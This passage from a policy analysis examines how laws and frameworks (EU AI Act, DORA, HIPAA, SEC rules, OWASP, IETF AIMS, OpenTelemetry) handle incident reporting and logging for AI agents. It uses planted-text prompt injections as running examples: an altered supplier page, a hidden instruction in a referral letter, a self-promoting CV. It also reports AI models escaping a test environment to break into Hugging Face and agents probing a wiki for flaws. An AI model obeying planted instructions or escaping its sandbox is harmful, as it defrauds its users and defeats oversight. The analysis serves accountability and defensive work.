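It could also settle whether a knowledge base is part of "the AI system". When a provider supplies the software and an employer fills it with documents, the employer might regard them as its own data and delete them freely. The draft's emphasis on reconstructing events suggests they should be kept, but the ban is addressed to the provider, not the employer.

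Article 73 also does not expressly require anyone to suspend routine deletion. If a provider's software automatically erases logs after six months, that is not an "investigation", although it may destroy the same evidence. The draft's references to log files and the availability of data support pausing such deletion after an incident.

### Why no provider has to report yet

Article 73 has the same timing problem as the monitoring duty in Article 72. The July 2026 amendment kept Article 73's start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

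The Commission addressed this problem in December 2025, when the postponement was still a proposal. Its slides are in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a working document for member states. The Commission argued that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so even if high-risk duties elsewhere in the Act already apply, nobody is subject to them yet. Its example was Article 86, on the right to an explanation of a decision, but the same reasoning covers Article 73.

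Official summaries since then fit this reading. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention incident reporting for high-risk systems among the rules that authorities enforce from August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, goes further in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, saying that the reporting duty itself starts only with the postponed high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. The two descriptions differ legally but have the same practical result for a provider.

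Some systems will be exempt from incident reporting for longer, because the exemption for unchanged systems already on the market covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. If a recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 caused a serious incident in 2029, its provider would not have to report it under Article 73 unless the provider had significantly changed the agent's design in the meantime.

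The Commission has also been late with the guidance, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and held a consultation until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendment. Spain's AI supervisor has published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

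### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. These are the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The duty began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

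The Commission's template adds a schedule to this vague deadline. According to act legal, a provider sends updates every four weeks after its first report until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule suits agent incidents because an investigator may need weeks to find out which stored text an agent acted on.

Which incidents count as serious is less clear, because the Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems but not for models. Model providers have to rely on the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. Three incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 show how much remains unclear.

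In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were behind it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the EU AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

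The second case relates more closely to planted and stored texts. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also probed the site for security flaws. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to disclose when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was filed without undue delay.

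OpenAI filed no formal report about the third incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The Commission confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

Article 55 would be of little help to the payments company. Its agent may run on a model with systemic risk, but one misdirected payment is unlikely to count as a serious incident. Even if the model's provider investigated, it might have only the inputs and outputs that passed through its servers, and not the supplier page's editing history, which the payments company holds.

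### When the AI Office can order data kept

The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a more direct way to preserve evidence. Under the new Article 75a(6), the Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain the system. It can also require the company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act.

This power covers the agents that the AI Office supervises because the same company or group made both the agent and its model. It also covers AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If any of these systems is high-risk, its provider will report incidents to the Office instead of a national authority.

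The retention power is not limited to high-risk systems. The Office could use it against the maker of a general office assistant, for example while checking compliance with the Act's transparency rules. The Office has no authority over a business that only uses the assistant, unless the business belongs to the maker's group. For a business outside the group, the order would protect the logs on the maker's servers but not the altered page in the business's own files. The power would not cover the payments agent at all if the company had built it on someone else's model.

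A company that ignores a retention order risks the same maximum fine as a provider that fails to keep its logs. The European Union also lets the Office impose daily penalties for several kinds of obstruction, but not for ignoring a retention order.

An order also comes too late for data that the company has already deleted. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but a high-risk system's logs must be kept for at least six months, so they may be gone long before then. The power is most useful if the Office learns of an incident early, but Article 73 imposes no duty to report incidents involving agents that are not high-risk.

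### California and New York

Two US states regulate incidents involving frontier models, and both also place the duty on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

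The definition is narrow. It covers death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control over a model or from tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception markedly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

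New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Neither law would require a report about the payments agent, which injured nobody and only cost one company the money spent on packaging. California's definition might not even cover a model that escaped and broke into another company's servers, if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena use the Hugging Face case to argue that information-sharing requirements need to improve.

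### Sorting the causes

None of these laws sets out how to investigate an agent. Ezell and colleagues offer a method in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrowing from the study of accidents in other complex systems. They divide the possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how people built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and harness.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular run, including the task, the available tools and any text that the agent read.
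- **Cognitive factors** are errors in how the agent processed all this, such as misunderstanding a request or choosing a bad action.

In the payments example, the altered page is a contextual factor. To confirm this, the investigator needs the activity log, including the text of the 50 passages and the tool call. The payment tool may also have contributed if it accepted a new account number without human confirmation. The investigator would learn this from the tool's documentation and permissions.

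The system factors may include a harness that ignores authorship when ranking passages, and standing instructions that don't cover changes to bank details. An activity log may not reveal either weakness, so the investigator also needs the system's documentation and, ideally, access to the system for testing.

The cognitive factor is harder to establish. If several of the other passages contained the correct account, as they may have, the agent either missed the conflict or resolved it wrongly. Ezell and colleagues list an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, as information that could help. If the agent wrote about both accounts and preferred the "updated" one, the investigator has a lead to test. If it wrote only about the thief's account, it may have overlooked the correct one or noticed it without mentioning it.

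Much of this material is sensitive. The log might contain other suppliers' contracts, and the system's documentation might help another attacker. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should retain and give to investigators on request. The payments company could report the wrong payment and the suspected page straight away, and retain the full passages in case an investigator requests them.

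### Reporting the whole sequence

A list of causes has no dates in it, and the order of events can determine what a company needs to repair. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes reporting agent incidents as trajectories, meaning sequences of steps rather than single events. The payments example could produce this one:

1. On 3 March, somebody alters the supplier page.
2. On 10 March, an employee asks the agent to settle an invoice, and the harness retrieves 50 passages, including the page.
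3. The agent pays the wrong account and saves the account number in its memory.
4. On 11 March, an employee notices the altered page and corrects it.
5. On 10 April, the agent retrieves its own note and pays the wrong account again.

A report about the second payment alone would describe an agent that ignored a correct supplier page. An investigator might then blame the model, a cognitive factor, when the agent had relied on a note from March. The full sequence also shows that the repair on 11 March was incomplete, because nobody checked the memory. It does not explain why the agent chose the altered account over the correct one on 10 March, so the investigator still has to examine the three groups of causes at that step.

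In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes that each incident involves one system and one occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit agreement. They want the guidance to recognise that interaction between systems can cause harm.

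The draft accepts indirect causes, so a provider could report the second payment as a delayed effect of the first. But its examples each involve a single system, and it gives no advice on where an incident begins or ends. On DseWiki, where thousands of agents left notes for one another, an investigator could treat each of the 14,666 edits as a separate event or all of them as one incident. Treating them separately would give the authority more reports than it could handle, while treating them as one incident would require a record linking each edit to the agents that later read it.

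## What do other laws and voluntary risk frameworks ask for?

Laws that never mention AI agents can still apply to an agent's actions because they regulate the business that uses it. A US stockbroker must document each order whether an employee or an agent places it, and a hospital must log activity in systems that hold patient data. None of the laws below expressly requires a business to record the passages an agent retrieved, although some cause part of that material to be kept for other reasons. The voluntary frameworks do not ask for the passages either, but one is more specific about tool calls.

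### US securities firms

Two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules govern the records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists records that a firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them and in what form.

For each customer order, the firm must write a memorandum with the terms of the order, the account and the time, and keep it for three years. If an agent places the order through a tool, the memorandum will include most of the tool call's arguments (the values the model fills in, such as the security and the quantity). The firm must keep some core accounting records, such as ledgers, for six years.

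Rule 17a-4 also requires firms to keep for three years the communications they send or receive about their business, which could preserve a planted text. Suppose an outsider emails a broker false news of a merger, and the broker's AI agent retrieves the email and buys shares for a customer. The firm would probably have to keep the email and would certainly have to keep the memorandum of the order, but neither record would show that the agent had retrieved the email before buying. If the agent had read the same news on a public website, the firm would probably have no duty to keep a copy of the page.

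The SEC also regulates how firms store these records electronically. A firm can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. Since 2023, it can instead use a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, from which the firm can recreate the original. These protections are strong but cover only records that the rules require, which don't automatically include an agent's activity log.

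Whether an AI output becomes a record depends on what the agent does, according to *AI compliance*, a podcast by the law firm Reed Smith (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026). Craparo says an output may be a record if it is evidence of a compliance process, but perhaps not if it is a draft that somebody edits and saves elsewhere. Diana considers customer chatbots the clearest case for capturing everything, and finds that case much harder to make for agents that employees use internally. Some organisations have responded by keeping Microsoft Copilot data for longer in their ordinary Microsoft 365 storage. An investigator might then find the data, but it would lack the protection against changes that a formal archive provides.

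FINRA, the industry body that supervises US broker-dealers, says its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make its results hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used. The report creates no new obligations.

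A prompt log would be useful to an investigator only if "prompt" meant the model's whole input, including the retrieved passages. If a firm stored only what its employees typed, the log would contain the request to buy shares but nothing about the merger.

### Hospitals and health insurers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to US health insurers, most health-care providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that hosts a hospital's AI agent is usually such a contractor. HIPAA's Security Rule requires these organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use patients' electronic health information.

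This audit-control requirement doesn't specify which fields to log, so each organisation has to decide what to record based on its own risks. Suppose a hospital's agent reads a referral letter containing a hidden instruction to send the patient's chart to an outside address. The hospital's log might show that the agent opened the letter at 9:14, opened the chart at 9:15 and sent a message at 9:16. An investigator could then suspect the letter, provided nobody had replaced it since. The hospital could probably satisfy the rule without logging the letter's text or even the recipient's address.

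HIPAA's six-year retention period covers an organisation's written policies and the documents that the Security Rule specifically requires, such as records of security incidents and their outcomes. The rule sets no retention period for ordinary activity logs. A hospital that deletes these logs after 90 days may therefore still have its record of an incident years later, but not the logs needed to explain it.

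The Security Rule also requires hospitals to protect patient data against improper alteration. This covers logs that contain patient data, but the rule does not separately require tamper-evident logs. The rule also gives hospitals a reason to log less. If the log held the agent's full context, each entry would be another copy of a patient's medical history, and the hospital would have to protect it like the chart itself. Logging only the identifier and version of each document is easier, and it works if the records system keeps old versions.

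### Financial firms in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to about 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, payment institutions, investment firms and insurers. It aims to keep their computer systems secure and running. Those systems include any AI agents the firms use, whatever the agents' status under the AI Act.

The detailed logging rules are in Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774. Firms must log events related to access, system changes, IT operations and network traffic, among others. They must also protect the logs against tampering and deletion, detect logging failures and synchronise their systems' clocks, which helps investigators put entries from different systems in order. Article 12 sets no fixed retention period, so each firm chooses its own, taking into account why it logs an event and what its risk assessment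 found.

Tool calls are system activity, so a bank could hardly leave them out of its logs entirely. The rules do not specify whether the log must include the calls' arguments, but it must be detailed enough to detect anomalous activity. A bank could not recognise an unusual payment from a log that omitted the receiving account, which is a good reason to record it.

The case for logging retrieved texts is weaker. In the Bunq test, the planted instruction was in a transfer's description field, which a bank would keep anyway as part of its transfer data. However, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to show that the assistant had read the description before it relayed the phishing message.

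DORA requires more after an incident. Firms must record all incidents affecting their computer systems, and the delegated regulation requires them to keep the evidence, though for no longer than necessary. Their contracts with technology suppliers must also oblige the supplier to help with an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. A bank whose vendor runs the harness could use this clause to ask for the agent's logs, but they would include the retrieved passages only if the vendor had recorded them.

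The payments company is not a financial firm, but its bank is. If the company lost its own logs, the bank should still be able to provide the account number and amount of the misdirected payment, but it would have no record of the 50 passages.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado was the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces that law, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

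The law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about a person's access to, or terms for, one of these areas:

- education;
- employment;
- housing;
- financial services;
- insurance;
- health care;
- essential government services and benefits.

Colorado's law places duties on developers and deployers that do business in the state. It would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that pays a packaging firm's invoices.

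Deployers must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after each decision. These records may include, for example, version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risk. Developers must keep similar records, including the notices of important updates they sent to deployers, for three years after creating them. An investigator could use these documents to establish which version of a recruitment agent rejected an applicant in March. The law does not mention tool arguments, retrieved texts or protecting the records against alteration.

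One of its provisions comes close to covering retrieved data. If a covered system contributes to a decision that harms somebody, such as a rejected job application, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also give the person a way to request the "types, categories, and sources of personal data used". Suppose an agent rejected an applicant because it had retrieved a web page falsely claiming that her last employer dismissed her for theft. If the deployer names the page, she can dispute the claim and ask for a human review.

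This right would not expose every planted text. If a rival had hidden an instruction in his own CV telling the agent to rank him first, the data about the rejected applicant could still be correct, and a list of that data's sources would not reveal the attack. Deployers also have to provide such details only to the extent that the developer has given them the necessary information. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, and those rules may specify how precisely a deployer has to identify a source.

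The law's liability rules could lead companies to keep more records than the minimum. In a discrimination case, a court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share of responsibility. Holland & Knight points out that the law also voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for the other's own discriminatory acts. An employer trying to show that the developer's software caused a discriminatory ranking will need evidence of what the software did with the applications, which a changelog doesn't provide.

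The law has large exceptions. Health-care organisations subject to HIPAA are exempt from most of it, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers count as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms. Medical devices under federal supervision are also exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the record-keeping duties. Until 2030, a company that can still correct a violation usually gets 60 days to do so before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

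### NIST's framework and its 2026 drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups organisations' work on AI risks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an AI system's functionality and behaviour should be "monitored when in production". Under "manage", organisations should follow and document a process for tracking and responding to incidents.

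These goals do not specify what to log. A company could monitor its payments agent by counting failed payments each week, and those counts would never reveal the altered supplier page. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests checking the origin of training data and whether the data used in retrieval-augmented generation is well grounded. Checking the retrieval data could catch a bad page before an agent reads it, but it does not record which pages the agent read in a particular run.

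NIST AI 300-1, a draft published in July 2026, addresses a related problem by offering templates for public documentation. Its scope, as quoted in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), is "only documentation of AI datasets and models", with whole systems left for later. A developer could therefore fully describe the model inside a payments agent but find no defined field for the approval step meant to stop a suspicious payment. Zhao proposed in a comment to NIST that the documentation cover what decides whether an action takes effect.

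The other draft, NIST AI 200-2, is about evaluating AI systems. According to the draft, benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets" instead of the quality being evaluated. Evaluation records can help an investigator learn whether anyone tested the agent against planted instructions, and which version they tested, but they contain nothing about the run that went wrong.

NIST's work on agent identity comes closer to what an investigator needs. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper on how software agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. The centre asked for comments on how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to track the origin of prompts and other inputs. The paper sets no requirements. Tracking the origin of inputs is the topic that matters for planted texts.

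### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, like NIST's, but is specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, make named people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare the people who will use it.

The framework advises organisations to start from the purpose of their monitoring when deciding what to log, such as stopping a harmful action in time or finding a fault afterwards. It also advises them to prioritise high-risk activities, such as financial transactions and changes to database records, and suggests logging an agent's plan and reasoning so that users can check them.

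A company that followed this advice would watch the payments agent closely, since each of its tool calls is a financial transaction. It would have good reason to log the account number. The advice supports logging the retrieved passages less directly. The company would need them to explain a wrong payment, but if it only wanted to stop unusual payments, it could compare each account number with the ones it has paid before. The framework sets no retention period and does not require tamper-evident logs.

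The logged reasoning might lead an investigator to the supplier page, but it would not prove which passage determined the account number.

### OWASP's list of agent risks

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* lists the ten main risks of AI agents and has no legal force. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, released it on 10 December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. Each entry describes a kind of attack or failure and gives countermeasures, some of which involve logging.

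Three entries matter most for tracing a payment to a text. ASI01 covers attackers who change an agent's goal, for instance through indirect prompt injection. The log-software company Graylog summarises the logging advice for such attacks as "continuously log agent activity, track goal states and tool use" in *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*. This monitoring should raise an alert if the payments agent suddenly began to export the supplier list. It would probably miss the altered account number, because the agent's goal would still be to pay the packaging firm.

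ASI02 covers the misuse of tools that the agent is allowed to use. For this risk, OWASP recommends logging the arguments of tool calls in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. These arguments are the account number and amount for the payments agent, or the recipient and attachment for an agent that sends email.

ASI06 covers poisoned memory and context, which includes the altered supplier page and the note the agent saved from it. OWASP advises keeping track of where stored information came from. If the company did this, the note with the new account number would refer to the supplier page, and someone investigating the second payment could trace it back to that page. But the advice does not expressly ask for a copy of every text the agent retrieves.

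### The IETF draft on agent identity

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. One of its working groups is developing a document on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. The document is known as AIMS, short for "AI Identity Management System". The July 2026 version is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). By September, the working group had adopted that version and replaced it with the group's own draft.

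AIMS builds on OAuth, a widely used method for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorisation server issues the agent a token, a digital pass that shows which services the agent may use and for whom. The agent presents the token to a tool, and the tool decides whether to carry out the request. The language model itself never receives the token, so a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal it.

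Kasselman and colleagues treat logging as a security measure. Operators must be able to "reconstruct agent behavior and authorization context after execution", and each audit log must contain at least:

- the agent's verified identifier;
- the user or system for which it acted, if any;
- the tool or resource;
- the action requested, and whether the agent was allowed to perform it;
- the time, and an identifier that links related events;
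- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access or similar measure, and its cause.

The draft requires records to be tamper-evident, and how long to keep them depends on each organisation's security policy. The tamper-evidence requirement applies only to those who claim to follow the draft, which is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

If these fields record a stable identifier for every agent and the user behind every request, a bank can tell a customer's authorised agent from a stranger's, which banks now find difficult. In the payments example, the log would prove that the company's own agent made the payment on behalf of the employee who asked for it.

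### The missing recipient

Zhao compares the AIMS fields with OWASP's advice and finds that AIMS requires a record of the action requested, but not of the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. In ASI02, OWASP asks organisations to log these arguments.

If the same agent made one payment to the packaging firm and another to the thief, both log entries could meet the AIMS minimum with the same details: payments agent, on behalf of the same employee, payment tool, "create payment", allowed. Only the time and the linking identifier would differ, so an investigator could not tell from these entries which payment was the wrong one.

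The gap follows from the draft's purpose. An authorisation server decides whether an agent may use the payment tool, and it often doesn't need the account number to do so. Arguments can also be sensitive, since they may include names, medical details or the text of a message. The seven fields are a minimum, and the draft also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct a task's complete chain of calls and resulting actions. An organisation that fully followed this recommendation would probably log arguments too, although the draft doesn't require it.

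AIMS has a mechanism that could record some arguments. When a service passes a request to its internal components, it can exchange the agent's token for a transaction token, which is valid for only one transaction and can include the payment amount. Nobody can then change the amount without invalidating the token. But Kasselman and colleagues also repeat the standard advice that, for privacy and security, servers should log a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the whole token. The log could therefore lack the amount even if the token included it.

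The missing arguments also make it impossible to verify approvals. In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external email, and its agent sends an attachment to a press address. The agent's own log contains a click on "confirm" under an employee's account, but the authorisation server has no record of a permission for that email. AIMS does not accept such a click alone as authorisation. The confirmation might have been for another recipient, or the agent's software might have recorded it wrongly.

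Zhao turns this into a short proof. Assume that the organisation under audit may leave things out of its own records, while independent systems such as the authorisation server record accurately what passes through them. A policy requires a person to approve every payment together with its account number. Now take two possible histories:

1. The employee approved a payment to the account that received the money.
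2. The employee approved a payment to a different account, and the agent changed the number afterwards.

If the independent records omit the account number, they can be identical in both histories. An auditor applying a fixed rule to them must then reach the same verdict in both, but "the policy was followed" is false in the second. So no reliable rule can confirm the claim from these records, and adding more entries without account numbers would not help.

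One remedy, which Zhao suggests, is to add the arguments to the AIMS minimum. An individual draft submitted to the IETF proposes another, which is to link each authorisation to a digest of the request that the agent actually sent. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. An investigator who has a copy of the payment request can use the digest to check that the copy is genuine. Somebody still has to keep the request, though, because the digest does not contain the account number.

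Another IETF draft would have each participant in a task produce its own audit records and pass along the information needed to connect them. It would also allow independent logging by a third party. In the payments example, the harness, the payment tool and the bank could each record the same payment.

Even a log that recorded every argument would give the investigator only part of the answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two networks that meet at each tool call. The first consists of the people and programs that passed authority to one another, and the second consists of the texts and data that went into the decision. AIMS covers the first network thoroughly, but the altered supplier page belongs to the second. The page had no authority, yet it supplied the account number.

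None of the seven mandatory fields records the model's context. A company could follow the draft exactly and prove that its agent had permission to pay, but still not know which document the account number came from.

### Which instruments cover retrieved texts

None of the instruments in the table expressly requires an operator to record the full text that an agent retrieved. Under the SEC's rules, a firm must keep such a text if it independently qualifies as a required record, such as an email to the firm. Colorado's law gives people the right to ask for the sources of personal data, and OWASP recommends tracking the origin of stored information. FINRA suggests storing prompts, which would capture the retrieved passages if a firm stored the model's complete input. The table includes the AI Act for comparison.

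| Instrument | Binding? | Tool arguments | Retrieved texts | Tamper evidence | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Yes, for broker-dealers | Terms of securities orders | Only if a required record in their own right | Unerasable storage or a trail of changes | 3 or 6 years |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Yes, for health care | Not named | Not named | Not required for logs as such | No period for ordinary logs |
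| DORA and its logging rules | Yes, for EU financial firms | Not named | Not named | Protection against tampering required | Set by each firm |
| Colorado SB26-189 | Yes, from January 2027 | Not named | Sources of personal data, on request | Not required | 3 years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Not named | Not named for agents | Not required | At least 6 months |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Not named | Not named | Not specified | Not specified |
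| Singapore's agentic AI framework | No | Not named, but priority for high-risk actions | Not named | Not specified | Not specified |
| OWASP agentic list | No | Yes | Origin of stored information, not full text | Yes | Not specified |
| IETF AIMS draft | No | Not in the minimum fields | Not in the minimum fields | Yes | Set by each organisation |

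## What must a record hold for an action to be traced to a document?

An investigator explains the misdirected payment by working backwards from the bank transfer to the tool call, then to the text the model received, and finally to the supplier page. Each stage needs its own record and an identifier that links it to the stage before. No law or framework yet lists all these fields for agents, but they follow from the questions the investigator must answer.

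### Working back from the payment

For the payment itself, the record needs the tool call's full arguments, the authorisation and the result. The authorisation should state exactly what somebody approved, including any account number. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends also logging which version of the company's rules was in force at each step, so that an auditor can repeat the check and get the same decision. The result shows whether the bank executed or refused the payment.

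The record must hold the exact context, in its original order, for the model call that produced the payment. A list of retrieved passages is not enough, because a harness may shorten passages, drop some to fit a length limit or add its own text. The context also includes the descriptions of the agent's tools, which Ezell and colleagues point out can contain planted instructions too. To replay the call, the investigator also needs the model's exact version and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

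The record of the retrieval needs the search query, the version of the index, and each passage's identifier, rank, score and content hash, which is a fingerprint of the passage's text. With the index version, an investigator can repeat the search and see what it missed. For example, a list of the top 50 passages would not show that the contract with the correct account number ranked 51st and so never reached the model.

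For each note in the agent's memory, the record must include the step that wrote the note and the text it came from. Otherwise, the investigation of April's payment ends at a note whose source can't be traced.

### The record for the payments example

The values below are invented. The right-hand column gives what an investigator could no longer establish from the record if that field were missing.

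| Field | Entry | Lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Run** | | |
| Run and step identifiers | Run 5127, steps 1 to 4 | Which retrieval preceded which payment |
| **Retrieval, step 1** | | |
| Query | "packaging firm invoice bank details" | Why the search returned this page |
| Index version | Build of 9 March, with the name of the embedding model | What the search missed |
| Passage identifier and version | Supplier page 118, revision 7, passage 3 | Whose edit to look up |
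| Content hash | 9c41… (32 bytes) | Whether a copy found later is the text the agent read |
| Passage text | "Please use our new account, ending 4471" | What the page said, if nobody kept that revision |
| Rank and score | 12th of 50, 0.83 | Whether a limit of 10 passages would have excluded it |
| **Model call, step 2** | | |
| Exact context | Standing instructions, request, passages in order, tool descriptions | Whether the passage reached the model, and what to replay |
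| Table of labels | "in-12" means supplier page 118, revision 7, passage 3 | Which text the agent meant when it cited "in-12" |
| Model version and settings | Full version name, temperature 0 | Whether a replay tests the same model |
| Output | Proposed payment and any written reasoning | Whether the model or the harness chose the account |
| **Action, step 3** | | |
| Arguments | Account ending 4471, €18,400 | Where the agent tried to send the money |
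| Authorisation | Employee's request to pay the firm; no approval of an account number | Whether a person approved this account |
| Result | Bank confirmation, 10 March, 14:03 | Whether the payment went through |
| **Memory, step 4** | | |
| Note, writing step and source | "Packaging firm's account ends 4471", from supplier page 118, revision 7 | Why the agent paid the same account in April |

Some of these fields can replace one another. If the supplier page keeps all its old revisions, for example, the identifier and version are enough to recover the text. External web pages usually offer no such history, so the agent's copy may be the only one. The bank's own record of the account number can also substitute for the arguments.

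### Detecting a failure without finding its origin

A sparse log can be enough to detect a failure but useless for explaining it. Zhu and Pu (2026) measured this in *TelemetrySuffBench* with 312 artificial runs. In each run, an agent had to update one ticket, document or order. In 216 of them, an early component chose a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looked wrong until a later step used the reference to change that record and a final check detected the mismatch. The payments example has the same structure, because the agent reads the altered page well before any money moves.

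Five language models then read the logs and tried to identify the step where the fault began. With the full log, they found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu reduced the log to a cautious set of generic fields that fit the OpenTelemetry standard, the models still detected failures almost perfectly (an F1 score of at least 99.5%) but found that step in at most 0.5% of cases.

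Removing only the reference that the component had chosen cut the models' accuracy to zero. This partly follows from the design, because Zhu and Pu built the faulty runs in pairs that look identical without that field, so nobody could have located the fault in both. The faults were also accidents, not attacks. Even so, the benchmark shows that a record of which tools ran, in what order and with what status is not enough to tell where a wrong value came from.

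The choice of logging product also affects how much of an agent's decision a reader can reconstruct. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, checked this using one worked example from each of six trace formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the agent's reasoning was a common gap. These results are not enough to rank the products, because each format had only one example and one person classified them.

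### What OpenTelemetry captures, and what it leaves optional

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software from different vendors a common format for traces, measurements and logs. A trace consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call. The project's conventions for generative AI specify the fields of each span and classify them as required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in. Software records an opt-in field only if somebody switches it on.

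The table draws on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Operation | Required or recommended, some only if available | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, temperature and other settings, token counts | Standing instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| Retrieval | Data source, number of passages requested | Search query, identifiers and scores of the documents |
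| Tool call | Tool name and description, call identifier | Arguments, result |

With the opt-in fields switched off, the payments trace would show that the agent requested 50 passages from the supplier files, sent the model about 16,000 tokens and called the payment tool without an error. It would include neither the account number nor the supplier page.

OpenTelemetry says that software should not capture instructions, messages and outputs unless the operator opts in, because it considers them sensitive and often large. This makes the setting easy to overlook. In Greptime's (2026) code example, calls to OpenAI's models produce conforming spans automatically, but someone must enable the capture of prompts and answers.

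With every option on, the trace would contain most of the record described above, including the full input and the payment's arguments. But the retrieval span has no field for the index version, and it requires only an identifier and a score for each document, not a version or a hash. Software may also let users shorten the recorded messages, which could cut off the passage needed to trace the action.

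For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the trace. This lets a company restrict access to the content while its engineers continue to use the traces. However, OpenTelemetry's conventions still list a common format for these references as future work, so an investigator may have to learn each vendor's own format.

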